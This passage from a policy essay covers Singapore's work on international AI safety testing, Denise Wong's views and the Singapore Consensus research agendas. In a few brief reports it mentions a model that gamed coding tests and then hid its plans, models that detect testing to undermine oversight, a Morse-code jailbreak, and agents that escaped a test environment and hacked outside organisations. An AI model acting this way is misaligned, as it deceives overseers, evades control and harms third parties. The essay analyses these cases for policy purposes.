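None of these tests certifies a model. When the network published the ten-language results, it warned readers not to take them as a sign that any system was safe or fit for release. Customers also could not use most of the results to choose a product, because the later reports conceal which model got which score. The models in the first two exercises are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models.

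The tests do not bind developers either. Vij and colleagues offer developers "potential learnings", which a company is free to ignore. Some members have legal powers, as the EU's AI Office does under the AI Act, but those powers come from their own laws, not from the network.

The joint tests have done more to improve methods. The pilot exposed hidden differences in settings, and the teams in the next exercise agreed on more of the settings in advance. After finding that judges had misread replies, Singapore used two judges instead of one for the agent test and kept their verdicts off the annotators' main scoring sheets. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, keep results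 comparable and find faults, all of which had caused trouble in the joint tests. Singapore's institute published a companion piece on testing finished applications as well as the models inside them, and the network plans to work on agents next.

Members have not shared the work equally. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own framework. Canada, which is much richer than Kenya, has no documented runs either, so money alone does not explain the division. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger part. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. Singapore currently has unusual influence for a small state because it wrote the annotation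 guides that other institutes used to score replies in their own languages.

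## Wong's public comments on scientific cooperation and the Singapore Consensus

Wong has argued that countries need a shared understanding of AI because many parties build and use it and nobody yet knows enough about it. She made this argument most fully in July 2025, when she described Singapore as "a convener and a neutral platform" for scientists. She cited the Singapore Consensus as an example, a list of AI safety research priorities that scientists drew up at a meeting in Singapore that April.

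### Wong's interviews

In late 2024 Wong answered questions for a series on women in government technology, and Roy Choudhury published her answers as *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*. She said she constantly marvelled that "a small and agile team can have a significant footprint globally". She also said Singapore was convening discussions of AI governance in ASEAN and beyond. Her examples included a regional AI governance guide endorsed by ASEAN's digital ministers and the pilot joint test with the US and the UK.

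Foo (2025) wrote up the July 2025 interview, held at Singapore's Personal Data Protection Week, in *PDPC's Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore's Data and AI Future*. Wong began with Singapore's position as a small country with an open market. She said that an AI product involves many parties, including the model's developer, the firms that build on it, outside testers and the end user. She added that the technology is new and "there's a lot that we don't know yet". She concluded that countries need to work out together their priorities and "what we think good looks like".

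Wong did not explain why having many players makes agreement more urgent, but an example shows the reason. A bank in Singapore might use a chatbot built by a local firm on an American model and tested by a British company. If the three countries defined a safe system differently, the bank could not tell what the test had established.

Her practical answer was to map frameworks onto each other. Officials take each requirement in one framework and look for its counterpart in another, so that a company can do the work once and reuse the evidence. Singapore has done this between its AI Verify testing framework and three others:

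- the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI;
- the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, under which AI developers describe their own safety practices.

Wong said a company that follows AI Verify would "most likely" also be aligned with the frameworks mapped to it, which lowers the company's compliance costs. The qualification is warranted, because a mapping doesn't oblige a foreign regulator to accept a Singaporean test, and two requirements with similar wording may demand different amounts of work.

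Wong also listed the international bodies where Singapore was active. She led a working group on privacy and AI within an OECD group of 70 or 80 experts. She said Singapore was "simply acting as a convener" for the April meeting.

She took a similar position on ASEAN a year later, when DPEX Network asked whether Singapore would push its approach on its neighbours as the association's chair in 2027. "We do not enact approaches for ASEAN," she replied. She hoped to promote privacy-enhancing technologies during Singapore's chairmanship, but said that some neighbours already knew them well and that Singapore could learn from them.

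In May 2026 Wong moderated *Building AI's Guardrails*, a panel at ATxSG. Four of the five speakers contributed to the second edition of the Consensus, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The fifth was Google's head of government affairs. The programme includes no remarks by Wong, and a moderator's questions would be weak evidence of her views anyway.

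*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, praises the Consensus as a "living document" and argues that research should take account of Southeast Asia's needs. Its authors identify themselves only as "representatives" of IMDA and members of the OECD's expert network. Wong fits that description, but some of her colleagues may too, so the article should be treated as evidence of IMDA's view rather than hers.

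### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, around the time of a large machine learning conference there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. The contributors included Wong, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several AI safety institutes. They took part "in their individual capacities", whereas Wong is Singapore's nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

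A committee of eight academics, including Bengio, wrote a consultation draft before the meeting. The participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the writers revised it over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement. The research falls into three areas.

**Risk assessment** means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. Tests miss things. Song and colleagues mention a model that gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after its release. Trust between testers and developers is another problem, so the Consensus calls for infrastructure in which the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the exact tests.

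**Development** covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does. Specification is difficult. In one case, a model found loopholes in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to plan such tricks, it learned to hide the plans.

**Control** covers work after deployment, including monitoring a system and intervening when it misbehaves, tracking AI across the wider economy, and helping society adapt.

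The committee took much of the Singapore Consensus from the International AI Safety Report and from the research agendas of companies and institutes. The Consensus uses the report's definition of general-purpose AI, and Sören Mindermann, who worked on the report, helped coordinate its writing. Unlike the report, the Consensus is mainly a list of what researchers should try to find out, and it leaves out policy research.

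The argument closest to Wong's is that companies and countries compete over AI but still have "areas of mutual interest", because some safety research gives nobody much of an advantage and an accident anywhere hurts everyone. Song and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. They acknowledge that this cooperation has limits, since a country may gain by warning others that a new model could help criminals but may want to keep secret the methods used to bring out that ability.

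### The 2026 edition

The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. (IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* also counts 17 May, and it puts the first meeting in May 2025, apparently by mistake.) Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July. Wong is again among the contributors, as are employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The Chinese contributors in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes, so the second meeting reached some of the companies whose behaviour matters for AI safety.

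The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention is not enough. It also sets clearer priorities. The first edition was so broad that nearly every safety researcher could agree with it without giving up a preferred topic. The second identifies three critical needs: dealing with misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing models that can undermine oversight, for instance by recognising that they are being tested.

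A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, as Teo had expected in New Delhi. One, "least privilege", gives an agent only the access its task requires, and another, "interruptibility", requires that people be able to stop it. The contributors drew on practices at leading AI developers, and they acknowledge that the evidence is stronger for some principles than for others. Systems of several interacting agents are among the least understood.

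### Does agreement change what rivals do?

Agreeing on what to study is much easier than agreeing to limit AI development. Having an employee on a list of contributors doesn't oblige a company or government to fund a project, share a result or delay a model. Neither list names a US federal agency, although American companies and universities are well represented. China's government had a slightly closer connection to the second meeting, through two contributors from a state research academy.

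The most damaging evidence comes from the 2026 edition itself, in which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". They consider the science on child sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt it, which more research will not fix.

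That July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported that their own systems had hacked other organisations, according to *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026). People from all four companies had contributed to the 2025 Consensus, which made monitoring and intervention a priority.

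Fifteen months is a short time for a research agenda to produce results, so it would be unfair to conclude that the Consensus failed. The best reply to the objection is that agreement on research makes it easier to agree on rules later. A government cannot sensibly ban a dangerous capability that nobody knows how to measure, and rivals are unlikely to accept a limit if each distrusts the other's tests. Scientists can also cooperate on measurement while disagreeing about the danger. The 2025 contributors, for instance, agreed to study loss of control even though some experts thought it implausible and others thought it likely.

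There are some signs that research is leading to action. Teo (2026) welcomed offers to fund the Consensus's priorities in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, but did not say who had made the offers or how much they were worth. The July edition called for shared incident reporting in every area it covered. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot of such reporting on 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. The summer's break-ins might have prompted his proposal even without the Consensus, so the link between the two is only suggestive.

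Singapore's government acts as though scientific agreement is not enough. Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that on 24 September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, argued that countries with different regulations could still agree on evaluation and incident reporting, and so avoid reckless competition. Two days later Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan went further at the United Nations and proposed a framework convention on AI safety, which could create obligations that the Consensus cannot. He thought it too late to ask for a pause while the US and China were speeding up, but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

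### Is Singapore a neutral host?

Singapore wants to profit from AI. One of the aims in IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* is to "foster a thriving AI industry", and Wong's job includes promoting adoption. Teo told the scientists in May 2026 that Singapore meant to become a leading AI hub, and that safety was "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She said a company choosing where to put a research centre should consider whether the place is trusted and well governed. The following month IMDA announced a safety partnership with Microsoft, some of whose staff contributed to both editions, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026).

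IMDA's role also went beyond "simply acting as a convener". Two of the five people who coordinated the writing in 2025 worked there. In 2026 an IMDA official joined the steering committee, and four of the seven members of the secretariat came from the agency.

Some of the paper's wording sounds like that of Singapore, the host. Song and colleagues open by saying that a trusted ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation", and three months later Wong told Foo that Singapore wanted "just the right amount of guardrails for maximal innovation". The similarity may be a coincidence, or the phrase may have come from IMDA's writers.

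If IMDA tried to soften the science, it had little success. A host intent on reassuring investors would probably have produced a milder document. The 2025 edition discusses loss of control and quotes a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The 2026 edition warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

Wong's claim is easiest to defend if she meant neutrality between rival countries. Singapore has no frontier developer competing with OpenAI or Alibaba, and the 2026 steering committee had members from Berkeley as well as Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab. Singapore's commercial interest may even encourage neutrality, because part of what it is selling is a reputation for fairness, which it would lose by favouring one side.

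This defence doesn't cover how quickly the world should adopt AI, on which Singapore and most of the companies that attended have clear views. Singapore is a plausible neutral host for Americans and Chinese, but not for people who disagree about whether to build the technology at all. A group that wanted to halt frontier development could reasonably see the meeting as favouring the other side, especially since its scope excludes policy research.

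### Targeted law and Teo's statements of autumn 2026

Foo also asked Wong whether Singapore might move towards more prescriptive rules for high-risk AI, like those in the EU's AI Act. She did not rule it out, but described a different approach in which frameworks and tests come first, so that people can agree on what good practice is, and "proportionate and targeted legislation" deals with the worst harms. Her example was a law against deepfakes of candidates during elections. In August 2026 she said that PDPC tries not to be too prescriptive in its guidance, because companies have different resources. She compared safeguards to seatbelts, which let a car go faster.

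The government held the same position in the summer of 2026. Answering a member's question in Parliament on 7 July, Teo's ministry, MDDI (2026), said that existing laws already addressed many AI risks, and that the government would add to them where they proved inadequate and it could design a suitable response. It gave the same election law as an example. The member had also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people, and MDDI did not commit to this. On 8 September MDDI described its transparency guidelines for chatbots as a "voluntary baseline".

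Teo's tone changed over the next month. On 17 September she extended her New Delhi comparison with aviation, writing that AI would "in time to come" need a similar safety regime, according to Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). Chee reported that on 2 October she called the AI companies' own safeguards important but insufficient, partly because malicious users can turn to open models and run them privately. She wanted "clear limits on what AI can do", with stronger safeguards and more human oversight for actions that could do more damage. By 6 October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

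Wong and Teo agree that rules should be proportionate to the harm, but the aviation comparison implies much broader regulation than Wong described. A law on election deepfakes bans one kind of content for a limited period, whereas aviation rules govern the manufacture, maintenance and operation of every aircraft. If AI were regulated like aviation, mapping voluntary frameworks would no longer be enough, because companies would need regulators to recognise each other's approvals.

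So far the change is mostly in what ministers say. Teo set no date for an aviation-style regime, and in her October posts she relied on IMDA's existing framework for agents and on better cyber defences. That month, Singapore and several other countries asked frontier companies for transparency and early warning, as AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) shows, but the companies can refuse. Wong's latest interview came out on 26 August, three weeks before Teo's aviation post, and it is not known whether Wong's view has changed since.
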